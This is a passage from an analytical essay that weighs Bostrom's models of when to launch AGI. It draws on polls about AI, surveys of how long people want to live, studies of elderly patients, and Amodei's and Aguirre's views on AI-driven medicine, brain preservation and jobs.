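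People can also judge AI's effect on their own lives differently from its effect on society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI is bad for society, but 50% said it is good for them personally. The worries are often about ordinary life. In June 2025, half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and only 5% expected an improvement, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters have to choose which worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control. Many people who are content with their lives share these fears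 about jobs and relationships, although most of them would let AI continue under better rules.

### Beyond the United States

"Most people" is a claim about eight billion people, and Americans are about 4% of them.

One of the most recent polls from outside America is Russian. Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI may slip out of human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real") reports that 18% thought them definitely justified, 41% thought them more justified than not, and 31% thought them exaggerated. Evidently people outside America share the fear. But the question was whether the danger is real, and a Russian who thinks it is might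 still want his country to build AGI before America does. Worry about AI is also growing in Britain, as the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates.

The United States, Russia and Britain together have about 7% of the world's people. India and China have more than a third, and people there have generally been more positive about AI than Americans are. This is weak evidence about AGI, because an Indian farmer who likes an app that identifies crop diseases may not want a machine that can do everyone's job. He might still welcome AGI, especially if he has no doctor nearby and little to lose from upheaval. The polls support the claim that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. They don't show that most of humanity wants this, and still less that most of humanity wants nobody to build AGI.

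### Old and young

Bostrom's models imply that old people have the most to gain from building AGI quickly, since they are the least likely to survive a delay. If opinions followed self-interest, old people would want AGI sooner than young people do. Some polls show this pattern, but others show the reverse.

| Poll | Opinion | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, United States, May 2025 | Companies should take AI slowly | 74% of Gen Z | 91% of Baby Boomers |
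| AP-NORC, United States, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% of those under 30 | 60% of those aged 60 and over |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, United States, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 65% of those under 30 | 53% of those aged 40 and over |
| Russian Field, Russia, November 2026 | Fears of losing control are justified | 49% of those aged 18 to 29 | 68% of those over 60 |

The wording probably explains part of the difference between the first two. The Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults asked whether businesses should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*) or advance rapidly and accept some errors (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). Few people oppose getting things right, and retired people who have seen many products go wrong may especially value it. Millennials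 were the least cautious group, with 63% choosing the slower option, so even in this poll caution didn't rise steadily with age.

Gallup found that Americans grew less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of growing more positive, and that the shift was largest among young adults. This could partly explain why young adults look more worried than their grandparents in this autumn's polls, but young voters were already more cautious than older voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025. In YouGov's poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, however, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. CBS News found in September that views didn't closely follow age.

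Concern about work is a more likely motive for young people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs and that Gen Z is the most pessimistic group. A 22-year-old has much more of a career to lose than a 70-year-old.

The AP-NORC result fits Bostrom's prediction about interests but doesn't confirm it. A woman of 75 who is asked about the pace of AI may never have thought that a delay might make her miss a treatment for ageing, and the question doesn't mention it. Even in that poll, 60% of people her age thought AI was going too fast. Either most older Americans don't believe that speed would help them, haven't considered it, or care more about something else, such as their grandchildren.

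### Cures, and the risk people would accept for them

Medicine is the most popular reason for building advanced AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a larger share than for any other benefit. Americans are pessimistic about many of AI's other effects, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expect it to benefit medical research.

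"Ending disease, aging, and death" did less well, with 58% calling it a good reason to build superhuman AI and 22% a bad one. It is tempting to conclude that people want cures but not endless youth. But the question concerned a more powerful and more frightening kind of AI, and support for every benefit was lower there, so the gap may have little to do with ageing. (What people say about living much longer is a subject of its own.)

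These polls don't measure how much danger people would accept in return for these benefits. The same person can say that curing disease is a good reason to build AI and that extinction is a good reason not to, without saying which matters more to her. Bostrom's models depend on that comparison.

In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, yet a few weeks earlier CBS News had found that very few wanted AI stopped completely. Some people must therefore see a high risk of extinction and still not want AI stopped completely. Perhaps they count even a 2% risk as "high" when the outcome is extinction, or think that stopping is impossible or would only let China get ahead. They might also believe the benefits are worth the risk, but we can't assume that without asking them.

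A pollster could ask people directly whether they would accept a 1% chance that developing a treatment to end ageing for everyone kills everyone, then raise the figure until they refuse. The answers would need careful interpretation, because most people are bad at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and some would refuse to accept any risk to other people's lives, which would also be informative.

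A citizens' assembly would be a better way to ask this question than a survey answered on a phone. A few hundred randomly chosen people could spend several weekends hearing from engineers, doctors and critics and arguing with one another before saying how long they would wait and what risk they would accept. Anthropic's consultation on Claude's constitution was much narrower. The conclusions of an assembly on AGI would still depend on who picked the speakers, and an assembly held in Ohio couldn't represent people in Namibia.

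## What people say about living much longer

The argument that delaying AGI leads to deaths depends on people wanting the years they would lose. The woman with cancer clearly wants the next ten years. But most of the gain in Bostrom's models comes from centuries of life beyond the usual span, and it is much less obvious that people want those.

In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults to what age they would choose to live, and let them enter any number up to 200. The median answer was 90, and only 5% went above 120. Life expectancy at birth in the United States is 78, according to Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025), about twelve years below the median answer. *To Live or Die* describes a study of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, who gave similar answers. About a quarter wanted to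 reach 100, and just over half wanted to live into their eighties or nineties.

The age people want to reach isn't simply their life expectancy plus a few years. Black Americans wanted to live to 95 on average, though their life expectancy is 74, while Asian Americans wanted to live to 85, which matches their life expectancy. Men wanted to live five years longer than women did, although they die about five years younger. No group's average was close to 120.

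These answers depend on how people imagine the extra years. Someone who nursed her mother through dementia may answer "80" because she is thinking of her mother at 85. When Pew Research Center asked adults under 65 what worried them about life in their seventies and beyond, those with worries most often mentioned money (28%), physical problems (24%), and loneliness or relationships (16%). Only 3% mentioned death, though a question about life in old age is unlikely to prompt that answer.

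### A treatment to reach 120

A better test is to ask people whether they would take a longer life if offered one. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) did this in a telephone survey of 2,012 American adults. Interviewers described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 56% said they would not want the treatments themselves and 38% said they would, but 68% thought that most other people would.

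If everyone answered honestly, the 68% were wrong about their neighbours. But they may have been right if some respondents hid their own wishes. Wanting to live to 120 can sound greedy or vain, and Bostrom points out that people may adjust their answers to fit social norms. Respondents may also have overestimated how selfish or afraid of death other people are, or expected to be in worse health than others at that age. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, so we shouldn't treat 68% as the true level of demand.

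People could also say no for different reasons. About two-thirds of respondents expected that only wealthy people would get the treatments, that longer lives would strain natural resources, and that scientists would offer the treatments before they fully understood the effects on health. A good trial might persuade someone who refuses because she thinks the treatment is untested, but it might not persuade someone who thinks such treatments are unnatural, as 58% of respondents did. More than half had heard nothing about the idea before the call, so many were giving a first reaction.

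Capable AI doesn't seem to have changed how long Americans want to live. The median ideal lifespan in the 2013 survey was also 90.

### When the extra years are healthy

The 2013 question specified slower ageing but not what condition people would be in at 110. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people objected to frailty rather than to long life. They asked 1,000 people online whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely under three conditions: keeping a youthful mind and body, only a youthful mind, or only a youthful body.

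When only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65% chose to live to 85. When both stayed young, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% wanted no limit. Of the people who had chosen 85 in either of the first two cases, 70% switched to 120 or more. This is good evidence that many people refuse a longer life because they fear decline.

The survey is weaker evidence that most people want to live for centuries. It offered nothing between 85 and 120, so anyone who hoped to reach 100 in good health had to choose a much shorter life or a longer one than they wanted. The two worse conditions also reminded people of decline, which could make the full promise look better by comparison. In a separate survey of 1,500 people by Donner and colleagues, 74% wanted to live to 120 or longer if their health was guaranteed, and 57% did without the guarantee, a much smaller difference. The 57% is also well above the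 38% who wanted treatment in 2013, so something besides health must affect the answers.

*Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,003 adults in Singapore, whom interviewers visited at home in the summer of 2024. The survey asked how long they would want to live if they could keep "optimal physical and mental health forever". About 65% chose more than 60 and up to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

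| Survey | Promise about the extra years | Answers on offer | Share wanting 120 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, United States, 2013 | Slower ageing | Yes or no to treatment | 38% |
| Donner and colleagues, United States | Youthful mind and body | 85, 120, 150 or no limit | 80% |
| Donner and colleagues, same people | Youthful mind or body, not both | 85, 120, 150 or no limit | About 35% |
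| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore, 2024 | Optimal health forever | Five bands, from 60 or less to over 150 | About 8% (over 120) |
| Pew Research Center, United States, 2025 | None | Any age up to 200 | 5% (over 120) |

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture explains the difference between Singapore and America, and they cite a study in which people in Hong Kong and Taiwan tended to want shorter lives than Germans and Americans did. That may be part of it, but the surveys also offered very different answers to choose from. A normal lifespan was one of the middle choices in the Singapore survey and the lowest in the American one. People who have never thought about a question often base their answer on the range of choices they are given. "Optimal health" may also mean something less than youthful health, since a man of 85 could consider his health optimal if he can climb the stairs.

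People may welcome longer lives but become less enthusiastic as those lives get longer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons chose between imaginary worlds. Most (69%) preferred two million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75. When the two million would live 200 years, only 52% still preferred the smaller population. The preference for fewer people with longer lives began to reverse once people were living to 150. The sample is small, and the question was about other people's lives.

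### When family and friends live on too

A woman might refuse to live to 150 because everyone she loves would be dead. Bostrom imagines friends and family also staying alive and healthy, but none of these surveys asked people to suppose that. The 2013 question came closest, because treatments that let "the average person" reach 120 would presumably work for a respondent's friends and family too, though respondents could easily miss this.

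There is good reason to think such a promise would change some answers. Among Americans under 65 who were at least somewhat excited about their later years, 29% told Pew Research Center that they looked forward to more time with family or friends, and 23% specifically mentioned grandchildren. Only 3% mentioned inventions and technology. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports Australian interviews in which some people were reluctant to give up years of life because they wanted time with loved ones. Others would accept a shorter life to avoid becoming a burden. The review *Preferences for health-related quality of life* describes a Dutch study that found the same two motives. People valued life in poor health more if they thought their families would miss them, and less if they thought of themselves as a burden.

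If people didn't age, they would have much less fear of becoming a burden. But they might not have grandchildren to keep them company if people who lived for centuries had far fewer children. So we can only guess how much the promise of company would increase people's desire for a very long life.

### Politics, cryonics and health spending

Some of Bostrom's critics think behaviour is better evidence than surveys. They argue that if ordinary people wanted to live for centuries, societies would make it a priority, which they don't. Donner and colleagues believe the public does want long and healthy lives, but they complain of the same neglect. They write that chronic diseases of old age account for 75% of spending by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, while research on ageing itself gets a tiny fraction of that sum.

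But people seldom campaign for things they think impossible. In 2013, 69% of Americans expected a cure for most cancers by 2050, but 73% thought the average person would not live to 120 by then. A voter who asks for cancer research and ignores ageing may want cures for both but expect only the cancer cure to happen.

Almost nobody signs up for cryonics, the preservation of a person's body or brain at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. This might seem to be further evidence that few people want a very long life. If 42% of American adults really wanted unlimited life, as the survey by Donner and colleagues suggests, that would be more than 100 million people, and one might expect many of them to try the only option on sale.

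People who want to live much longer may still have good reasons not to pay for a chance of revival. Some may think it has no real prospect of working. The arrangements are expensive and strange, and relatives may find them morbid. Even if the procedure worked, people might wake among strangers in a world they didn't recognise, which is very different from living on at home in good health. The lack of customers is therefore weak evidence about whether people would take a pill that kept them young.

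The low uptake of cryonics may mainly reflect how people value very distant years. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the average person's remaining life expectancy. Anyone who believed that cryonics offered such a chance, and who valued distant years as much as near ones, should want a cryonics contract as much as the rest of their natural life. Most people presumably think the chance is far smaller than 3%. But if many people would put it at a few per cent, hardly any of them act as though a year in the distant future were worth as much as next year.

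Health spending, however, suggests that people do value longer life. *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine* puts the world's health spending in 2021 at $9.8 trillion, or 10.3% of global GDP. The economists Hall and Jones, whom Bostrom cites, argue that the share spent on health rises as countries grow richer because extra goods lose their value faster than extra years of life do.

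Much of this money pays for care that doesn't extend life, such as relieving pain, replacing hips and treating conditions that would never kill anyone, and patients often spend an insurer's or a government's money rather than their own. Health spending shows that people care a lot about being well and about not dying of the illness they have, but it doesn't show that they want to be alive in 500 years.

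The Singapore survey suggests that people separate wanting better health from wanting a longer life. About a third of respondents were willing to take existing drugs, such as those for diabetes, to improve their health. They had just read that the drugs were safe for most people, which probably made them more willing. Respondents' willingness had no relation to how long they wanted to live and depended mostly on whether they thought the drugs would work.

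### Patients over eighty

People near the end of life can say what more time is worth to them without having to imagine being old. Bostrom used such patients' answers to argue against the full cup view. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centres and asked each to compare a year in their present health with a shorter time in excellent health. A patient who thought nine months in excellent health was as good as twelve in her present state would be willing to give up three months of life for better health.

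On average, patients judged 9.7 months in excellent health to be as good as a year in their current health. Bostrom is right that more than two-thirds, 68.6%, would give up at most one month of that year for excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so at least 150 patients must have rated it lower and still been unwilling to give up more than a month.

Bostrom leaves out some of the study's evidence. At the other extreme, 6% of patients would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a whole year in their present state. Tsevat and colleagues stress that preferences varied greatly and that doctors should ask each patient. The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated their reluctance to give up time by only about 18 days on average, but a fifth were wrong by three months or more. Surviving patients' reluctance had grown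 by about two weeks when the researchers asked them again a year later. The study covers only patients who could be interviewed and understood the task, which presumably left out many with dementia.

*What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that in five research centres, people who cared more about prolonging life gave up fewer years in exchange for better health. Refusing to give up time therefore seems to reflect a wish to go on living, not just having got used to being ill. In a Dutch study, older people were also less willing than younger ones to make this trade.

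Other patients appear to value health over a longer life. *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning* reports that 76.6% of the patients in one trial would prefer care that was more likely to shorten their lives but caused no major health problems, while 23.4% wanted to live as long as possible despite a higher risk of such problems. This is compatible with Tsevat's result, because these patients were choosing whether to risk a worse condition, whereas Tsevat's were deciding whether to shorten a life they already knew.

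Only 2.5% of the patients in the trial thought life in their present health was barely livable or worse, but more than 60% thought this of each condition they were asked to imagine. Those conditions may have been much worse than their own. Still, a healthy person of 30 who tells a pollster that living to 80 is enough may be making the same kind of judgement about an old age she hasn't experienced.

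### Wanting more life without wanting centuries

A person can be indifferent to immortality and still strongly wish not to die soon. A man of 50 may sincerely say that 90 years are enough. At 89, if he is well, he may want to see his granddaughter marry at Easter, and then to meet her first child. He could keep wanting a little more time for a very long time without ever wanting to live to 1,400.

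There is some evidence that people's ideal lifespan rises as they get older. In 2013, 19% of younger American adults gave an ideal lifespan of 78 years or less, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. This fits what the hospital patients said, although part of the difference arises because hardly anyone who is already 80 will give 78 as their ideal, and the generations may differ for other reasons.

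People may also end up living very long lives without having asked to. If medicine cured heart disease, then dementia, then frailty, most patients would probably accept each treatment because they didn't want the condition. Surveys that ask about living to 120 or 150 may therefore underestimate how many people would use radical life extension if it came in stages. But people who would accept a cure may not want society to take a large risk to get it sooner.

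How many of the extra years people value matters a great deal for that decision. The average person in Bostrom's simplest model has 40 years left and would die at about 73. If years after 90 counted for nothing, a successful launch of superintelligence could add only 17 years that mattered, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 1 − 40/57, or about 30%. If people valued life up to 120, it would be about 54%. Both figures are still very high because the model counts only the length of present people's lives. But the claim that even a 90% risk could be worth taking depends on people valuing centuries of extra life, and most people don't ask for that long when a pollster lets them name any age.

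## Whether longer and better lives depend on AGI

Someone who would like ten more years of life has reason to resent a delay to AGI only if AGI would have provided those years and nothing else could. Bostrom's basic models assume both, since death rates in them stay at current levels until AGI is launched and drop the same day if the launch succeeds. In reality, the benefits might come years after the launch, and other research might bring some of them without AGI.

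### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument that AGI would bring cures soon is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, considers the five to ten years after somebody builds "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI. He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. According to McCarty's summary of the essay in *Levers for Biological Progress*, doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers. Amodei also thinks that human lifespans might double. These are projections about AI that nobody had built when he wrote.

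Many biologists doubt AI's value to their field because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei answers that they have the wrong sort of AI in mind. He means a virtual biologist that does nearly everything human biologists do, including inventing methods and running experiments, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do.

He then argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few researchers often make several of them and because many could have been made much earlier. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years or so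 to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made, and most don't depend on one another, a very large number of clever researchers could pursue them all at once.

The CRISPR example supports his case less than it seems to. In hindsight, we forget the thousands of other bacterial oddities that turned out not to matter, so the 25-year delay may reflect how hard it is to know where to look. A virtual biologist could look in many more places, but turning a discovery into a treatment also takes time. Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023, and talent alone would not have removed all of those eleven years.

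### Experiments, data and trials

Amodei concedes much of this. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people can take decades. The data are often poor because thousands of other things happen in a body besides the one a scientist wants to measure. Some experiments must also wait for the results of earlier ones. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

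He is more hopeful about clinical trials. He argues that most are slow because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge trial to show it is worth having. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because they worked so well, and he expects a really good drug could get through in about a year.

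Those vaccines could be tested quickly because the disease was spreading fast, so the trials didn't need to wait long for people to catch it. Few other treatments will have that advantage, and ageing takes decades. Still, a trial could soon show that a drug greatly reduced deaths among old people. In a country like the United States, about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so about 200 of 10,000 untreated volunteers of that age would die in the first year. If a drug halved the death rate, about 100 of 10,000 people who took it would die, a difference far too large to put down to luck. But a short trial couldn't show whether the drug would keep a 30-year-old young for a century. Amodei himself says medicine might double the human lifespan within his ten years without anybody yet knowing it.

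A doubling is also much less than Bostrom's 1,400 years. The average person in Bostrom's simplest model is about 33 and has 40 years left. If lifespans doubled from 73 years to 146, she would have 113 left, and the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/113, or 65%, instead of 97%.

### Who would be cured in time

Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, so even on his optimistic view many people who are now very ill would die before their cure came. Suppose ordinary research would cure the woman's cancer in twenty years, and AGI makes research ten times as fast as soon as it arrives. If AGI arrives today, the cure takes two years. If AGI arrives in two years, ordinary research will have done two years of the work by then. The remaining eighteen will take 1.8 years, so the cure will come 3.8 years from now. If she has three years to live, she survives in the first case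 and dies in the second. But if ordinary research would need forty years to cure her, she dies in both cases.

In Bostrom's basic model, a lag between the launch of AGI and the cures barely changes the best launch date, because each year of waiting still delays every cure by a year. In his 20% case, a ten-year lag lengthens the best wait from eight months to nine. But with that lag, an earlier launch would mostly save people who would otherwise die in ten years' time, many of whom feel well today, rather than patients now in hospital.

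Amodei compares what AI might do with what human biologists would achieve without it by the end of this century. If biologists would achieve all that, a ten-year-old girl in a rich country has a fair chance of living to see much of it even if nobody ever builds AGI, but her grandfather does not.

### What present AI has shown

The clearest success of AI in biology so far came from a much narrower system than the one Amodei imagines. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein folds into. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a whole doctorate, while AlphaFold takes about a minute. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei calls such systems a proof of principle because they solved important problems much better than people had, though he admits they are narrow tools in a narrow field.

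Predictions of protein shapes prove that AI can remove one bottleneck in finding drugs. But a doctor can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient or what side effects the drug will have. Roughly nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they turn out not to work. The best test of AI's value to medicine is therefore whether the drugs it helps find fail less often in people, which faster laboratory work can't show.

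Recent successes in mathematics also don't settle whether longer and better lives depend on AGI. A mathematician working with Claude can prove a theorem without waiting for biological experiments, and software can check the proof within a day. Nobody can check a cancer drug that way, so we should expect AI to transform medicine more slowly than it transforms mathematics.

### Tools instead of AGI

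Many opponents of AGI want more systems like AlphaFold. The fullest plan for getting AI's benefits without AGI is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that lacks one of these properties can still be extremely useful. For example, one program might be brilliant at designing antibodies but unable to do anything else, while another might be capable across all of medicine but need a scientist's approval before each step.

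Aguirre wants governments to set hard limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and to enforce them partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from liability. He expects tool AI to revolutionise medicine and speed up science. He admits that it would be highly disruptive, but thinks people could govern its risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. He leaves open the possibility that humanity as a whole might choose more powerful systems later, once it knew how to build and govern them safely.

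Aguirre and Amodei disagree largely about how much a human scientist slows research down. Amodei's virtual biologist appears to need all three of Aguirre's properties, since it decides what to investigate, invents the method and runs the experiment. But Amodei concedes that experiments on cells and patients can limit the pace of research, and in those cases keeping a person in charge adds little delay, which supports Aguirre. If a study in mice takes six months, a scientist who spends a week thinking over the AI's next proposal adds only about 4% to the time.

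If AI proposed ten thousand good experiments at once, scientists would have to read the proposals, and their attention would limit the pace of research. Suppose that tools made research three times as fast and AGI made it ten times as fast. (Both numbers are guesses, and the first is mine.) A cure that was twenty years away would take less than seven years with tools and two with AGI. Without AGI, patients who could have survived for two years but not for seven would die before the cure arrived. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than the usual comparison with no progress at all suggests.

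It is also uncertain whether AI built as a tool would remain one. A drug company whose AI waits for approval has an obvious reason to let it act without waiting, and general systems have recently been improving very fast. Aguirre's plan therefore depends on his limits holding for a long time against people who would profit by breaking them. Bostrom points out that narrow tools can also be dangerous, since they could help people make new biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

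### Research on ageing without AGI

Scientists were studying ageing long before anyone expected AI to help. They have lengthened the lives of mice with the drug rapamycin, even when the mice were first treated in late middle age. But mice often respond to drugs that do nothing for people, and no treatment has yet come close to stopping ageing in either species.

One critic of AGI estimated that companies were spending about $200 billion a year on AI research, while longevity research received well under $10 billion, and asked whether we would really do worse at ending ageing if we swapped the two budgets. Another participant in the same discussion, who is also very worried about AI, answered that humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand. That seems right about a sudden twentyfold increase, because there aren't enough trained researchers to spend it well. The objection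 is much weaker against a gradual increase, and longevity research carries almost no risk of killing everyone.

Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world reach superintelligence safely. Some of Bostrom's readers think such people could also solve ageing. But a child conceived next year would be unlikely to do useful research before about 2050, which is probably too late to help people who are ill or old now.

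Bostrom expects little in the near future from medicine developed without AGI. He argues that new treatments must pass long trials and then take more time to reach enough people to affect the world's death rate, and he adds that progress on longevity has been slow so far. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but a superintelligence's treatments would also need to be tested, manufactured and distributed. His models leave out that delay after a launch, even though he cites it as a reason not to expect much from AI that falls short of AGI. He could reply that a superintelligence would find ways around trials that lesser systems couldn't, for instance by predicting a drug's effects without giving it to anyone. It might, though even Amodei expects some delay.

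### Brain preservation as a way to wait

Supporters of brain preservation, a form of cryonics, propose it for people who will die before these advances arrive. Technicians would use chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain before it decays. The idea assumes that memories and personality lie mainly in the connections between brain cells. Patients can still wake up as themselves after deep anaesthesia or extreme cold has stopped their brain cells from firing, so a person's identity evidently doesn't depend on uninterrupted brain activity.

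Researchers who favour brain preservation have surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that such a patient could ever be revived. Nobody has revived one, so these are informed guesses. They also apply only to well-preserved brains, and someone who dies alone at night may not be found for hours, which could be too late to preserve the brain well.

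Even a modest chance of revival would make waiting less harmful. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in Bostrom's 20% case would grow from eight months to about three years. His paper leaves out brain preservation, but he agrees that progress with it would be a reason to launch later. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and that the main obstacles are social.

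People who expect the most from superintelligence have particular reason to take brain preservation seriously, since a machine that could make a woman of 90 young again might well be able to repair a preserved brain. But it couldn't restore memories if no trace of them remained, and if the launch went wrong, preserved people would be lost with everyone else. For the woman with cancer, preservation may be better than nothing, but it is a poor substitute for a cure, and it would be cruel to tell her that a delay would do her little harm because she can be frozen.

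### How a fall in ordinary mortality changes the best date

Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine reduced deaths during the wait. In one version of his model, death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone launches it. The best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". One reason he gives is that safety research progresses fastest just after AGI becomes available, so later years of waiting achieve little. The other is that the people in the model discount the future by 3% a year, which now affects the decision far more than their tiny chance of dying.

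It isn't obvious why anyone would hurry at all once people had stopped ageing. In the model they hurry because life after a launch is twice as good as life before it, and they are impatient for it to begin. The effect of that impatience is easiest to see in Bostrom's simpler model, in which safety improves at a steady rate. If ρ is the discount rate and the other symbols mean what they did before, the best time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

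[(m₀ + ρ) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + r).

The next table applies this to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, with life twice as good after the launch. The figures follow from his model, but he doesn't print them.

| Discount rate | Best wait at the model's usual death rate | Best wait if people have already stopped ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | launch at once | 5.4 years |
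| 1.5% a year | launch at once | 10.7 years |
| None | 6.4 months | 39 years |

Someone who valued the future as much as the present would wait 39 years. By then the risk would be about 0.3%, and 97% of today's people would still be alive. So the small effect that Bostrom reports depends on his assumptions about impatience and about when safety research progresses. He says that with a lower discount rate people might wait a long time. With ageing already cured, a person who still wanted to launch at a risk of 11%, as the 3% row implies, would be risking everyone's life for a better standard of living.

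A pseudonymous reader, DaystarEld, complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a fall in mortality is. The paper has eight scenarios for the progress of safety research, several discount rates and a model of repeated testing, but it treats medical progress without AGI as a side case. Yet Bostrom says a medical breakthrough could make the best launch date considerably later. DaystarEld thinks the main tables therefore assume that the chance of such a breakthrough is close to zero, and that they suit a patient over 60 with cancer and no family better than people in general. Bostrom added some remarks in reply but did not give an estimate.

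The complaint is fair, though a modest probability would change less than DaystarEld suggests. In Bostrom's example, a 90% cut in age-related decline would mean that a fifty-year wait led to about as many deaths as nine and a half years do now. If there were a one-in-five chance of that cut, and otherwise no improvement, the wait would on average lead to as many deaths as 42 years do now, which is still a terrible number. With an even chance, the figure would be about 30 years. A small chance of a breakthrough is a poor reason to commit to waiting fifty years, and a better reason to spend more on ageing research and decide again when we know whether it is working.

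### Work, wages and prices

Most people spend far more of their lives at work than in hospital, and AGI could make their ordinary years better or worse as well as giving them more years. Amodei expects AI to help cure most mental illness, which would improve daily life as much as any increase in income. He is much less sure how people would earn a living.

In the short run he expects people to do well. If AI takes over 90% of a job, a person can focus on the other 10% and get far more done, and he thinks the 10% will grow until it employs almost everyone. Whether it does depends on how much more of the work customers want. An accountant who needs a tenth of the time for each client could serve ten times as many, but her town may not have ten times as many people who need an accountant. If it doesn't, most of its accountants will have to find other work.

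Amodei thinks that in the long run AI will become so capable and cheap that this reasoning fails and the present economy no longer makes sense. If an AI could do a bookkeeper's daily work for five dollars' worth of computing, no employer would have much reason to pay a person more than that. Many prices would fall too, so her five dollars would buy more legal advice and entertainment than now. But her landlord would still own the only flats near her daughter's school, and AI can't make more land there. Someone who lived on wages could end up poorer in a much richer world unless she had another source of income.

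Employment figures from the past few years can test the short-run prediction but not the long-run one. If present AI mostly replaces people, the damage will probably appear first among young workers, because beginners do the routine tasks that employers can most easily hand over. A fall in hiring of young programmers isn't enough to prove this, since high interest rates or earlier overhiring could have the same effect. A fair comparison needs workers of the same age in jobs that AI barely affects. Even a clear result would apply only to systems that still leave people something to do, whereas AGI by definition would leave them very little, at least in office work. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time, which would help nurses more than bookkeepers.

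Amodei expects better health to make America's pension and health schemes easier to fund, because there would be many more people of working age for each retired person. That is plausible as long as people can still earn a living by working. If AI did most of the work, a healthy 80-year-old would pay little more tax than a sick one, though he would cost much less to look after. The government would then have to fund the schemes by taxing the wealth that AI produced.

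### Who would receive the gains

Aguirre argues that the companies building AGI aim to replace paid workers and so capture a large part of the roughly $100 trillion that the world produces each year. Shared equally among eight billion people, $100 trillion comes to $12,500 each. By Amodei's figures, output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. An equal share would therefore make the average person in sub-Saharan Africa about six times as well off, without any new technology. Nobody expects equal sharing to happen, and AGI wouldn't by itself make it more likely.

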